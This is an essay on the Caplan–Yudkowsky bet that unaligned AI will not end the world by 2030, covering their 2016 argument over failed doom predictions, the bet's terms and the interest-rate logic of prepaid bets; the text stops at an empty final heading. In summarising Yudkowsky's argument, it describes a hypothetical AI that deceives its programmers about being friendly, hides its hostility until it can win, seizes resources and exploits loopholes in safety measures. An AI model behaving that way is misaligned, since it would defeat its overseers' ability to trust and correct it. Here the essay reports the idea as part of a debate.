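# The Caplan–Yudkowsky bet on humanity surviving to 2030

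## The 2016 argument about predictions of doom

In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of artificial intelligence. Under the terms Caplan (2017) announced, Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world by January 1, 2030. The bet is still open.

Caplan teaches economics at George Mason University, and at the time of the bet he had never lost a public wager. His earlier book *The Myth of the Rational Voter* describes a "pessimistic bias", voters' tendency to think that economic conditions are bad and getting worse. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI from harming humanity. He worries about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people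 can. An AI is unaligned if its goals are not the ones its makers or humanity would want. The bet uses the word "nonaligned", but in 2016 both men still used Yudkowsky's older term, "Unfriendly AI".

Ten months before the money changed hands, Caplan and Yudkowsky argued in public about how to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. One way is to start from a base rate, which is how often something has happened in a set of similar past cases, called the reference class. Caplan reasoned similarly in his track-record argument, which holds that predictions of human doom have always failed, so a new one deserves a very low probability. He made this argument in his writing before and after the bet, but it does not appear in the bet's announcement.

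### Caplan's three steps

Caplan made the argument before the dispute over AI, in *What, Me Worry?*, a post from about 2006. He said he was skeptical of every prediction of disaster, from avian flu and resource depletion to the hyperinflation that some of his fellow libertarians expected, and admitted that he had no time to study each one. He observed that people who want attention compete to tell the scariest story, but granted that exaggeration alone proves little. His deeper reason was that humanity is still here. He argued that if fears came true at any appreciable rate, people would be back in the Stone Age or extinct, and that they are very unlikely to have gotten lucky "a million times in a row". He answered the objection that modern conditions are different by pointing out that conditions had already changed radically many times, from hunting to farming to industry and from tribes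 to monarchies to democracies. At each change, someone could have claimed, half plausibly, that the past was no longer a guide, and would have been wrong.

Caplan turned this into a procedure in *So Far*, posted on 24 March 2016. He began with five forces that have served humanity well up to now. Industrialization ended the general poverty of the farming age. Population growth increased the number of people with ideas, which sped up innovation. Computers made life richer and much more entertaining. Nuclear physics provided cheap, clean energy, and Caplan doubted that even the bomb had increased deaths on balance, since a conventional conquest of Japan would probably have killed more people than the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Immigration lifted hundreds of millions out of poverty and, in his view, did no clear harm to the receiving countries' institutions. Someone with a morbid imagination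 can picture these forces leading, respectively, to environmental collapse or global totalitarianism, mass famine, a hostile AI like the one in *The Terminator*, all-out nuclear war, and the ruin of rich countries' institutions.

Caplan wrote that imagining such endings gives nobody a reason to act unless they come with a probability, and that most people choose which nightmares to take seriously based on ideology. He proposed estimating the probability the way superforecasters do (the psychologist Philip Tetlock's term for people with unusually good results in forecasting tournaments). His first step is to remember that the base rate for true disasters is very low. The second is to see how long the good record has lasted and to give centuries of success heavy weight. The third is to see how common doom-saying on the particular subject has been. A long history of alarm counts *against* the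 latest alarm, because it measures how prone people are to paranoia about that topic. A new denunciation of industrialization is weaker evidence if critics were already denouncing it in 1750 than if everyone had been content until ten years ago.

Caplan did not score his five forces on these steps, and the results differ between them. In 2016, industrialization had a record of more than two centuries, electronic computers had about seventy years, and AGI, which Yudkowsky feared, had no record. The second step therefore gives much less reason for comfort about AI than about factories. Caplan ended by offering to bet anyone who was morbid across the board, and by asking the "selectively morbid" why the nightmares that keep them awake should be so much more compelling than the ones they ignore.

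### Yudkowsky's reply

Five days later Caplan reprinted an answer. Yudkowsky turned the challenge around and asked which of four statements Caplan would deny.

The orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence can serve any compactly stated goal, so making an AI smarter does not make it nice. Yudkowsky added that moral internalism is false, meaning that understanding what is right does not by itself motivate a mind to do it. Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different goals lead to similar, dangerous strategies. An AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible would have nothing against people, but it could turn the atoms in their bodies into paperclips. It would also have reason to improve itself, gain control of resources, persuade its programmers that it is friendly, and show no hostility until it is nearly certain of winning. The third statement, on rapid capability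 gain, was more guarded. It said that under scenarios "more plausible than not", AIs could gain ability very fast, end up far ahead of people, or both, though a deliberate effort might prevent this. From these three statements Yudkowsky derived the fourth, that Unfriendly AI is a critical problem that somebody has to solve.

Yudkowsky used three engineering comparisons to argue that alignment, the work of giving an AI the right goals, would be difficult as well as critical. The first was rocketry. Rockets undergo much greater stresses than bridges, so the practices that keep bridges standing do not keep rockets from exploding, and superhuman intelligence would put a similar strain on ordinary machine-learning practice. The second was a space probe to Neptune, which has to work the first time. Tests on Earth do not reproduce the conditions of the journey, and if the antenna fails, engineers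 cannot send a software patch. A superhuman AI with a faulty error-recovery mechanism could be just as impossible to fix. The third, which he stressed most, was cryptography, where designers also face an opponent. If something goes wrong in an AI's design, a powerful intelligence may look for loopholes in the safety measures, and a designer who blocks one bad behavior may get a very similar one next. Anyone can invent a code that they cannot break themselves, so a designer's confidence is weak evidence of safety. Yudkowsky complained that the people trying to build AGI took less care than engineers take over an ordinary bridge, because they could get existing systems to work without facing these problems.

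He then turned to the track record, which he mostly conceded. Technology has been good for humanity for a long time, though that record depended partly on Vasili Arkhipov, the Soviet naval officer who refused to approve the launch of a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. He called this a surface generalization, meaning a regularity in how things have turned out. A deep generalization concerns the causes of those outcomes, and it takes precedence when the two conflict. For hundreds of years, every year had a number lower than 2017, yet nobody doubted that 2017 would come. Carbon dioxide will keep warming the air past any temperature that local thermometers have shown, because its behavior is the deeper regularity. If telescopes showed a giant asteroid on its way to Earth, centuries of rising living standards would be no protection, because they would not change how gravity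 works. Human brains also did everything in the good record, so it may not hold for other kinds of minds, just as a statistic about one barrel of billiard balls may not hold for a different barrel.

Yudkowsky gave the same answer to the charge of selective morbidity. He would have to learn something very surprising about immigration to expect it to destroy the future. With AGI, he would have to learn something new to expect the future to go well, for example that alignment was far easier than it looked or that people had begun to take it much more seriously. He allowed that such news would not be extremely surprising.

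The asteroid example shows that a good record can suddenly stop being good evidence, but not that AGI is like an asteroid. Astronomers compute an orbit from undisputed laws and repeated observation, whereas in 2016 nobody had observed an AGI, and Yudkowsky's premises were arguments about how one would behave. He partly conceded this when he wrote that for many people the laws governing AGIs would not feel as crisp as gravity, and should not. A reader who is moderately confident in his causal account will therefore arrive at an estimate between the one that account supports and the one the record supports.

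### Caplan's answer

Caplan (2016) replied within about a day, statement by statement. He agreed that AIs are not automatically nice, but found the rest of the orthogonality thesis too full of jargon to judge. His whole reply to instrumental convergence was "Agree". He rejected rapid capability gain "in spirit". He thought Robin Hanson, a fellow economist at George Mason, had won the "Foom" debate, an earlier exchange with Yudkowsky over whether an AI could quickly get far ahead of everyone else. Caplan added that he would be grateful to have self-driving cars before his younger son was old enough to drive, ten years later. He also complained that Yudkowsky spoke of a "possibility" instead of giving a probability and a date.

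Caplan thought the conclusion that AIs are "not automatically nice" was a flimsy reason to worry, since the same is true of humans. The argument required a stronger premise, that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being *dangerously* un-nice. He found this plausible, but only because many governments would build such AIs on purpose, and that scared him no more than the un-nice governments that already exist. Given the part human error and passion have played in nuclear politics, he even found a larger role for AIs slightly reassuring.

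In the paperclip example, which Caplan had just accepted, an AI does enormous harm that nobody intended, so a malicious government is not required. Yudkowsky asked him in the comments whether he thought that a paperclip maximizer would be harmless even if it were smarter than people, that none would get much smarter than people, or that nobody would make one except deliberately. Caplan did not reply there, but his rejection of rapid capability gain suggests the second.

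Yudkowsky's comment also supplied some of the missing dates. He insisted that nobody has good knowledge of when AGI will come, but judged from his own plans that he was working with a horizon of 8 to 40 years, or 2024 to 2056. He also described what would count against his view. He would be "pretty shocked" if life as we know it were still going on two years after an AGI could pass as human in a one-hour conversation that tested every ability such a conversation can test. He would also be shocked if the world lasted long enough to see such a machine at all.

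### What a record of failures can support

Caplan's answer dealt with AI and did not address surface and deep generalizations, so neither man worked out how strong the record of failed predictions is as evidence. An eighteenth-century formula by Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough idea. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the formula puts the chance that it happens in the next trial at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). It assumes that the trials are independent and share one unknown chance, and that every value of that chance was equally likely before the first trial. After 100 failed predictions of doom and no correct one, the formula gives the next prediction a 1/102 chance of coming true, or about 1 percent.

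Even a one percent risk of doom is more serious than it sounds. In a 2008 Econlib post about a volume on global catastrophic risks, Caplan valued a human life at $10 million and calculated that a one-in-a-million risk to seven billion people has an expected cost of $70 billion. The same calculation with a risk of 1/102 gives nearly $700 trillion. In that post he also gave a 5 percent probability that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last for a thousand or more. There has never been a totalitarian world government, so Caplan too was willing to go beyond the historical record when he had studied the danger.

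The 1 percent holds, in any case, only if the new prediction resembles the hundred old ones. The failed prophecies that people usually cite are a mixed lot. Bailey (2023), in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, lists four:

- Bertrand Russell, in 1963, put the odds at three to one against humanity surviving the century.
- Paul Ehrlich, in 1968, expected hundreds of millions of deaths from famine in the 1970s.
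- S. Dillon Ripley, in 1970, forecast that 75 percent of animal species would be gone before 2000.
- Colin Campbell, in 2002, predicted that oil production would peak around 2022, with war, recession and "possibly even" human extinction to follow.

Only Russell and Campbell were talking about the end of humanity, and Campbell said only "possibly". Russell gave odds, which a single survival does not refute. If we count only predictions that a particular new technology will kill everyone, and find three that failed, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/5 that the next one will come true. Nobody should take that number very seriously either, since with so few cases it comes mostly from the starting assumption, but it shows how much the answer depends on the choice of reference class.

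Nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction, so every tally of such predictions will show zero successes, however great the danger was. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, calculated this selection effect for a simple case. If a giant eruption had an even chance of happening in some past period, and people had a one in ten chance of surviving it, only one in eleven of the histories that end with people alive would contain an eruption. Survivors who estimated the risk from their own record would therefore put it 5.5 times too low. The error grows without limit as the chance of survival approaches zero. They concluded that estimates based on history deserve no confidence for events certain to kill everyone.

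Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this is a mistake. He imagines a man, Jack, who lives many generations into the history of a planet where any eruption would be fatal. Jack was bound to find no eruptions in the past, because otherwise he wouldn't exist. But his species' long survival is still evidence that eruptions are rare, just as a thousand tails in a row are evidence that a coin seldom lands heads. A Martian who had watched from safety, and would have existed either way, should draw the same conclusion. Thomas's argument seems right, and it supports Caplan. If each of 100 predictions had carried a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, humanity would have had about a 1 in 38,000 chance of surviving them all.

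However, long survival is evidence only about dangers that were there all along. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed to calculate that the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. The bound held under several models of the selection effect, unless one assumes, implausibly, that observers could hardly have appeared any earlier. But it does not cover risks that earlier humans did not face, and they mention AGI among the technologies that call for caution. A reader signing as Koenfucius had made the point more bluntly in a 2016 comment on Econlib, arguing that nobody had the means to wipe out humanity until about ten generations ago, so the first 999,995 of Caplan's million lucky escapes involved no luck.

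This leaves Caplan only the evidence that survivors can collect, which comes from lesser disasters and near misses. Forecasters of doom have sometimes been right about lesser disasters. Another commenter on Econlib pointed to the European middle classes of 1913, many of whom feared for their property and liberties and went on to lose both. As for near misses, John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war in the 1962 crisis at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that if only one nuclear war in a thousand would end in extinction, the extinction risk in that year alone was more than four times their upper limit for all natural causes. Judged by past disasters and near misses, AI looked harmless in 2016, when no AI had come anywhere near threatening a society.

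Even this favors Caplan less than it might, because he had agreed with the premise that a dangerous AI would hide its aims until it was nearly sure of winning. If that is true, there would be few near misses to count, and the record would be clean whether Yudkowsky was right or wrong. This also makes Yudkowsky's view hard to test, which is a fair complaint against it. Caplan had conceded on Econlib (2007) that his skepticism about disasters was a "defeasible presumption", one that good enough evidence can overturn. Whether Yudkowsky's premises amount to such evidence depends above all on the one Caplan rejected, rapid capability gain, and the failed predictions of Ehrlich and Ripley have very little bearing on that question.

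## The terms of January 2017 and each man's reasons

Caplan ended his first 2016 post on doom by offering to bet, but an ordinary bet would have been useless to Yudkowsky. He would have to pay if the world survived, and if it ended, both men would be dead and his winnings would be worthless.

The solution is to give the pessimist his winnings at the start. As Caplan (2026) put it in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, "The optimist prepays the pessimist". The pessimist can then spend the money while the world still exists. He repays the optimist, with a gain, only if the world survives, in which case both of them (or their heirs) will be around to settle up.

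### Earlier versions of the idea

Yudkowsky had published a version of this in a 2007 blog post called "The Apocalypse Bet". He imagined one person who expects gold to become worthless in 2020 and another who expects it in 2030. The second pays the first an ounce of gold a year from 2010 to 2020. If gold still has value in 2020, the first pays back two ounces a year until 2030. Robin Hanson objected that such bets would only reveal interest rates, since people have many reasons for wanting money now and repaying it later.

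Garett Jones, another economist at George Mason, proposed nearly the same contract at Econlib (2012) and called it an "uninsurance policy". The seller takes the premium at once and pays out only if no disaster occurs. Jones suggested a repayment of $2 after twelve years for each $1 received today if the seller put up collateral, and perhaps $4 if he did not. He thought a prophet of doom would have trouble finding buyers mainly because they would doubt his promise to repay.

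Readers took up that doubt in *Betting on bad futures*, an online discussion of Jones's post. Someone sure the world will end in a year will probably have spent everything by then, which makes him a bad person to lend to. One reader answered that such a person could offer his house as collateral and keep living in it while he spent the loan. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky reread Hanson's objection, called it "a bit knockdown", and wrote that he should have just said "Oops" in 2007. So he knew years before he took Caplan's $100 that a prepaid bet looks a lot like a loan.

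Yudkowsky had also made such bets himself. Under Caplan's announcement, a commenter called entirelyuseless wrote that he had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008. Yudkowsky will owe him $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates an unaligned superintelligent AI and the world is not destroyed. LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky founded, lists this bet in its registry of members' bets under the name Unknown. The bet has no deadline, and Yudkowsky owes nothing until such an AI exists. It therefore tests his claim about what the AI would do more directly than Caplan's bet, which Caplan can win simply because nobody builds AGI before 2030.

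The registry also lists a 2012 bet with the same sums as Caplan's but a term of a hundred years instead of thirteen. Yudkowsky and a user called MixedNuts bet $100 in 2012 against $200, adjusted for inflation, in 2112. The bet was on whether the Earth would still exist in its current form, with most people not uploaded (copied into computers) and with disease, old age and work still part of life.

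### What the two men agreed

Yudkowsky wrote the terms, and Caplan printed them in his announcement. Caplan had to pay the $100 before February 1, 2017, and sent it by PayPal. The deadline is midnight GMT at the start of January 1, 2030. Caplan asked for no collateral, although his money would only double, a return Jones had thought fair for a secured contract. Unlike Jones's $2, Caplan's $200 is adjusted for inflation.

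If Caplan dies first, the money goes to whoever has the best claim to be his heir. If Yudkowsky dies, his main heir takes over the debt, but only if the inheritance is worth more than $200.

Most of the drafting went into defining the end of the world. For the world to count as ended, there must be no biological humans left "running around on the surface of the Earth", and an AGI outside human control must be diverting most of humanity's cosmic endowment to events of "little humane value". The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy in space that humanity's descendants could one day use. Yudkowsky wrote that he cared about the second condition, and guessed that Caplan cared about whether people would still be walking around. If the outcome is ambiguous, a third party acceptable to both will decide, mainly by asking what has become of the cosmic endowment. But if any humans who have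 not been uploaded remain on the surface, Caplan wins without arbitration.

The table applies these terms to some awkward cases.

| Situation at the deadline | Who wins | What happens to the money |
|---|---|---|
| People live on the surface under the rule of an AI | Caplan | Yudkowsky owes $200, adjusted for inflation |
| The only survivors are underground, and an uncontrolled AGI is taking the cosmic endowment | Yudkowsky | He keeps the $100 |
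| A person in control of an AGI meant to end the world and did | Caplan | Nobody is left to pay him |
| A builder turned an AGI loose, thinking it a great idea, and it ended the world | Yudkowsky | He had the $100 while the world lasted |
| Something other than AI killed everyone | Caplan | Nobody is left to pay him |

Caplan can collect only in the first of these cases. He noticed this, and wrote that he would have been happy to bet at the same odds on the world ending from any cause. The distinction between a deliberate destroyer and a reckless builder therefore doesn't affect the money in practice, but it does show what Yudkowsky meant by unaligned. In 2016 Caplan had found only deliberate harm plausible, whereas Yudkowsky expected trouble from people who meant no harm. Yudkowsky added that a builder who turned an AGI loose "would not surprise me".

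Yudkowsky gave up more in the clause on simulation and deception. The world counts as surviving if people still seem to be going about on the surface and nothing like AGI is definitely known to have happened. Neither man can argue that everyone is living in a simulation, or that a hidden AGI is fooling them. Without this clause, Yudkowsky could have disputed any result. But in his own theory a dangerous AI hides its hostility, so the world could look normal on the deadline and already be lost. If an AI hid its aims through 2029 and attacked in 2031, he would still lose the bet.

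### The price index since 2017

The repayment is tied to the Consumer Price Index, the main official measure of US inflation. Yudkowsky included a fallback in case the government retires or modifies the index, or it has "gone totally bogus under the Trump administration". The two men would then agree on another index or let a third party choose one. The aim was for Caplan to get back twice what he paid, and for the sum not to become "ludicrously small or large".

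The clause looked more relevant in 2025. On August 1, President Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the index, and claimed that the bureau's data were "rigged". *The Value of Reliable Statistics* (Bloom, Groshen and colleagues, 2026) found that uncertainty about economic policy rose sharply after the firing. But Trump was complaining about employment figures, and the firing does not show that anyone tampered with price data.

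Two months later a government shutdown stopped the Bureau of Labor Statistics from surveying prices for October 2025, and it never issued a report for that month, as it explained in *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index*. To calculate November's index, the agency assumed that most October prices had been the same as September's and that October rents had been the same as April's. This method understates inflation when prices are rising, and the agency expected the effect on rents to last until April 2026. Cameron (2026), in *Inflation report finds prices rose faster than expected before midterms*, noted that the report for October 2026 had no 12-month rate because there was no figure from October 2025 to compare it with.

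None of this gives either man a good reason to abandon the index. The bet depends on the change in prices between 2017 and 2030, so one missing month in the middle hardly matters. The agency routinely updates the weights it gives to different kinds of spending, but this does not threaten the doubling that the clause was meant to protect, even if a very literal reader could say that the government has already "modified" the CPI. Ordinary inflation has had a much larger effect on the debt. Consumer prices rose 22 percent in the five years to October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer prices up 22.0 percent over 5 years ending October 2026*. That would turn $200 into $244, before counting any inflation between 2017 and 2021.

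### Yudkowsky's reasons

Yudkowsky explained his reasons in a comment under the announcement on the day it appeared. In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each, one that AlphaGo, a program for playing the board game Go, would not beat the champion Lee Sedol, and one that Donald Trump would not win the presidency. He said he had sided with the superforecasters both times. Caplan, meanwhile, kept winning his bets. Yudkowsky decided to "exploit" Caplan's tendency to win bets and his own tendency to lose them by asking Caplan to bet against him on the end of the world. He required Caplan's announcement to mention both this plan and Yudkowsky's strong preference that the world not be destroyed.

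In April 2016, Caplan (2016) listed nine wins, no losses and thirteen open bets. Some of the wins were easy. For one, he put up $200 against $1 that Ron Paul would not be the next president. That is a good bet only for someone at least 99.5 percent sure, and anyone who makes enough bets like it will have a long winning streak. Other wins were at even odds, including a bet that Republicans would regain control of at least one branch of the federal government.

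The day after the November 2016 presidential election, Caplan (2016) reported that he had won three more bets: Hillary Clinton had lost, the Libertarian candidate Gary Johnson had received less than 5 percent of the vote, and Trump was not going to concede by Saturday. Trump's surprise victory decided the first and third bets. Yudkowsky was most impressed by the bet on the concession. Caplan had thought that Trump might refuse to accept defeat, but he won the bet because Trump won the election and had nothing to concede. Caplan (2020) later wrote that he had "ultimately won the conventional way".

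Readers disagreed about how much such a record means. Ted Sanders, commenting on the announcement, thought Caplan's skill lay in "finding people to make bad bets". In June 2017, when his record was 14 wins out of 14, Caplan argued at Econlib (2017) that one bet shows little but a long winning record almost certainly shows better knowledge and judgment, much as a tennis ranking is better evidence than a single match. A reader replied that fourteen wins on one subject would be more impressive than one win on each of fourteen subjects. Another observed that Caplan often bets on inertia. Yudkowsky said, "Bryan wins a lot of bets. It means something important," and told the doubters not to be too clever to see the obvious.

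Caplan's record probably means that he is good at spotting people who are too sure of dramatic change. But none of the 22 bets on his April list was about a new technology, and the dispute over AI is largely about whether past patterns will continue. Yudkowsky's losses were no better a guide. When he bet against AlphaGo, he expected too little of AI, which is hardly a reason to think he was now expecting too much.

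Several commenters tried to work out how seriously Yudkowsky meant the plan. Kevin Dick guessed that Yudkowsky saw a tiny chance that Caplan's betting somehow affects what happens. The bet would then be cheap insurance, about $100 for a minuscule chance of preventing an almost unimaginable loss. Yudkowsky would also have had to negotiate the terms sincerely for it to count as a real bet.

Dick compared this to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory that Yudkowsky has written about at length. A predictor who is almost never wrong offers you two boxes. One is open and holds $1,000. The other is closed, and the predictor has put $1 million in it only if he predicted that you would take just that box. Your choice cannot change what is in the closed box, yet people who take only that box nearly always get the $1 million. Dick cast Caplan as the predictor. If Caplan always wins his bets,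 the world will survive if he bets on it, so it makes sense to get him to make that bet.

Caplan's record does not support the comparison, because he won by choosing which bets to take, and this one was Yudkowsky's idea. A commenter called blink also doubted that Yudkowsky could assign much probability to Caplan's skill affecting the fate of the world. Yudkowsky wrote that he had been "humorously imagining" what he could gain from Caplan's luck, so the plan reads most naturally as a joke. Even if it was, Yudkowsky may have hoped, as the economist Scott Sumner suggested, that publicity would help people take the danger seriously.

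Yudkowsky also warned readers that the bet might not reflect a firm belief, writing that what had prompted it "does not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance on my part". He added, though, that when he wondered what to ask of Caplan's luck, his intuition, which he called his "System 1", had settled on the world lasting until 2030 as "the most I could reasonably ask". This suggests that he felt the danger was close, and it fits the planning horizon he had given in 2016. But he gave no probability, and an intuition about how much luck to ask for in a joke is weak evidence of one.

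### Caplan's reasons

Caplan called Yudkowsky's worry "fanciful" and offered no argument about AI in the announcement. He wrote that many people in Yudkowsky's position would have dismissed Caplan for having his head in the sand, but Yudkowsky was impressed by his record, and that they were betting "to bridge the gap and advance our knowledge". He saw it mainly as a bet that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates would stay below 5.5 percent a year. He thought rates that high were highly unlikely, but still "vastly more likely" than Yudkowsky's doomsday.

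In an earlier bet, made in September 2015, the pessimist instead agreed to pay Caplan up front. Caplan will owe eleven times that amount if a civil war kills 10,000 people before the end of 2045 in any European country that was not Communist in 1988. The pessimist could pay first because people survive civil wars and can collect their winnings.

Caplan also reads terms literally. In 2008 he bet that no large member country would officially withdraw from the European Union before 2020. When Britain voted to leave in 2016, he refused to pay until it actually left, and he won because it left about a month after the deadline. He told the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours that he did not want a reputation for "being more generous than the terms that I explicitly negotiated". He probably would not concede early to Yudkowsky if things started to look bad while people were still on the Earth's surface.

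In that interview, recorded in March 2022, Caplan also described the bet from memory. He thought the odds might have been "two-to-one", but he had put up $100 to gain $100, which is even odds before interest. He recalled offering to bet on human extinction in general, and Yudkowsky insisting that the bet cover only the surface of the Earth, to allow for survivors "in mine shafts". The written terms exclude anyone underground, though they do not mention mine shafts. Caplan did not mention the cosmic endowment, which Yudkowsky had said was the part he actually cared about.

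The larger difference concerns what Yudkowsky believed. Caplan told the interviewer that Yudkowsky "is quite confident in this hostile AI scenario coming to pass" by January 1, 2030. Yudkowsky had warned against this reading in a comment on the day of the announcement, which is better evidence of his view in 2017 than Caplan's memory five years later. Caplan used the present tense, so he may have been describing what Yudkowsky had come to think by 2022. If so, he needed evidence other than the bet, which Yudkowsky had proposed as a joke.

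## What the bet can show about belief in doom

When Caplan announced the bet, Scott Sumner asked how it differed from any other loan. A homeowner also won't have to repay his mortgage if the world ends. Sumner answered that two prominent people were going on record with predictions that others would notice. Without the public debate, he wrote, "it's really just a loan". If he was right, the terms are very weak evidence of what either man believes.

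### The break-even chance of doom

Suppose first that Yudkowsky had no other way to borrow. He received $100 in 2017, spent it, and will owe $200 in 2017 dollars about thirteen years later if the world is still there. A sum that doubles in thirteen years grows by 2^(1/13) − 1, or about 5.5 percent a year. Caplan mentioned this real interest rate in his announcement.

Let *p* be Yudkowsky's probability that the world ends before the deadline. Strictly, *p* covers every way it could end, since nobody will collect the debt after an asteroid strike either. Let *r* be the real rate at which he discounts the future, so that a dollar due in thirteen years costs him 1/(1 + *r*)^13 dollars today. He will have to pay the $200 with probability 1 − *p*, so he breaks even when

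100 = (1 − *p*) × 200 / (1 + *r*)^13,

which gives

*p* = 1 − (1 + *r*)^13 / 2.

| Real discount rate | (1 + *r*)^13 | Break-even chance of doom |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 50% |
| 2% | 1.29 | 35% |
| 4% | 1.67 | 17% |
| 5.5% | 2.01 | about zero |

Yudkowsky's side is the better bet for anyone who thinks doom is more likely than the figure in the last column, and Caplan's is better for anyone who thinks it is less likely. Because that figure depends on the discount rate, the side a person takes is only a rough guide to their beliefs. At a discount rate of 2 percent, Caplan's side suits both someone who puts the danger at 30 percent and someone who, like Caplan, finds it fanciful. At 6 percent, Yudkowsky's side is better even for someone who is certain that the world will survive. Neither man stated his discount rate. The commenter blink asked Caplan what present value he put on the bet,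 and complained that it had too many variables for anyone to infer much about beliefs.

### Why the probability drops out

The formula depends on the assumption that Yudkowsky could not borrow elsewhere. Suppose instead that a bank would lend him $100 at a real rate *i*, with nothing to pay until 2030. If the world ends, he repays neither Caplan nor the bank. If it survives, he owes $200 on the bet or 100 × (1 + *i*)^13 on the loan. The bet is the better deal only if the bank charges more than 5.5 percent. Before discounting, its expected advantage over the loan is

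(1 − *p*) × [100 × (1 + *i*)^13 − 200].

A higher *p* makes this number smaller but cannot turn a gain into a loss. Someone who puts the chance of doom at 1 percent will therefore make the same choice between the bet and the loan as someone who puts it at 90 percent.

The same holds for Caplan as the lender. He could have bought an inflation-protected government bond with his $100. The bond and Yudkowsky's promise would both be worthless if the world ended, so he only had to compare what each would pay if it survived. According to Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, the real interest rate on 30-year US government debt averaged 0.7 percent in 2022 and ended the year at 1.6 percent, and real rates never rose above 5 percent in the data they examined. The bet's 5.5 percent looks generous by comparison, and it would have looked just as generous to a lender who shared Yudkowsky's fears but meant to save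 the $100 anyway. Caplan called the deal primarily a bet on interest rates, but he did not add that his acceptance is therefore weak evidence of his confidence in humanity's survival.

Readers of Garett Jones's 2012 Econlib post had already noticed that someone who predicts doom can bet on it by borrowing, without a special contract. One wrote that such a person needs only "debt with a sufficiently long term". Another suggested a large mortgage on remote farmland from a distant bank, mostly repayable at the end, and found it odd that survivalists are not deep in debt. iter.ca's *Loans are bets on doom* gives landowners similar advice. It also calculates that a version of the bet that doubles the money in ten years has an annual interest rate of 7.18 percent.

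Such loans are hard to get without land, however. Few lenders will wait more than a decade for the first payment on money the borrower intends to spend, because many of the people who want such a loan would default. Greg Colbourn made a similar bet in 2024. In the discussion under Vasco Grilo's *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (2024), he explained that he could not get bank loans because he had no stable income, and that borrowing against his cryptocurrency cost about 10 percent a year. For someone in his position, *p* matters again, because the real alternative to the bet is to go without the money.

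### The debate on LessWrong

In 2022, a LessWrong member presented the prepaid bet as a meaningful way to bet on the end of the world, but commenters raised the loan problem, telling him that ordinary lenders offered better terms. Using a loan calculator, he found that $100 borrowed at 6 percent for thirteen years grows to $213, compared with the $200 that Yudkowsky would owe Caplan. The two deals seemed so similar to him that he called the bet almost a refusal to bet.

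His comparison is flawed because the $213 is a fixed number of dollars, whereas Yudkowsky's $200 rises with consumer prices. If inflation averages 2 percent, Yudkowsky will owe about $259 in 2030, the equivalent of borrowing at 7.6 percent. A 6 percent loan would have been cheaper, if anyone had offered him one on those terms. Actual inflation has been higher, and the rise in prices since October 2021 is enough by itself to take the debt past $213.

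The member then tried to rescue the bet by changing the odds. He reasoned that if Yudkowsky had to repay $400, about half would be interest and the other $200 would be a true stake against Caplan's $100. He then saw that this fails too, because a pessimist who could get a bank loan would take that instead of the $400 deal. He concluded that such a bet shows nothing about either person's confidence unless both are acting as if they did not understand basic finance. He emailed Caplan about the problem, and Caplan replied that he knew all this and had taken the best odds he could get.

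That conclusion is slightly too strong. Not everyone can get cheap long-term credit, and a pessimist who turns down good terms must have some reason. In a related argument, Grilo said in 2024 that a person who expects doom should borrow from banks until the next loan costs as much as the bet, and then take the bet as well. Someone who refuses the bet because loans are cheaper should be asking for more loans.

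### Keeping enough to repay

Other critics on the forum thought the scheme fails even without a bank. They argued that an honest pessimist must keep the money, because if he spends it he may be unable to repay Caplan, and that money he keeps until the world ends does him no good. The reply was that people both spend and save, and an extra $100 lets someone do a little more of each. Even if he saves it all, he has a bigger cushion against bankruptcy in the years that remain.

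For a sum like $100, the reply is right, because Yudkowsky can pay the $200 out of a later month's income and does not need to set anything aside in 2017. But the critics are right about any bet that requires full security. A pessimist with $1,000 who receives $100 and must lock up $200 has $900 left to spend before the deadline, so he is $100 worse off whether or not the world ends. He avoids this loss of spending money if he can keep using the collateral, as he could with a house. With most other assets, the security that makes the optimist surer of repayment removes the pessimist's reason to bet.

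Two commenters on Grilo's bet cited Yudkowsky for the view that a pessimist gains nothing financially if he has to lock up the repayment. In a short comment on long-term loans, Yudkowsky set three conditions. The time left would have to be "blatantly shorter" than it then seemed, lenders would have to be offering such loans, and there would have to be "something useful to actually do with the money". The last condition matters most for someone who wants to prevent the disaster, because even a few hundred thousand dollars may not buy much safety.

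Caplan drew a harsher conclusion in 2026. He wrote that he had never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the last years, and that doomers who took their own view seriously "obviously would so borrow". An example shows how far this is true. A woman plans to spend $100,000 a year for fifty years, then learns that the world has an even chance of ending in five. If each doubling of her spending adds the same amount to her well-being, and she can borrow at no interest, she should spend twice as much per year before the danger as after it, because she has only a one in two chance of enjoying the later money. That means about $182,000 a year for five years and, if the world survives, $91,000 a year from then on.

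So Caplan is right that she should bring some spending forward, by more than $400,000 in all. But the whole gain is worth only as much to her as 3 percent more spending every year, and any interest would reduce it. The trouble of arranging the loans, the fear of being poor if she is wrong, or her conscience could easily outweigh that. In 2007 Yudkowsky wrote that he expected never to repay a loan, and so would be uncomfortable taking one out unless the lender understood this. Caplan did understand it, which makes their bet more honest than borrowing from a bank that doesn't. A doomer's failure to borrow is therefore only weak evidence about his beliefs.

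### Reading doom from interest rates

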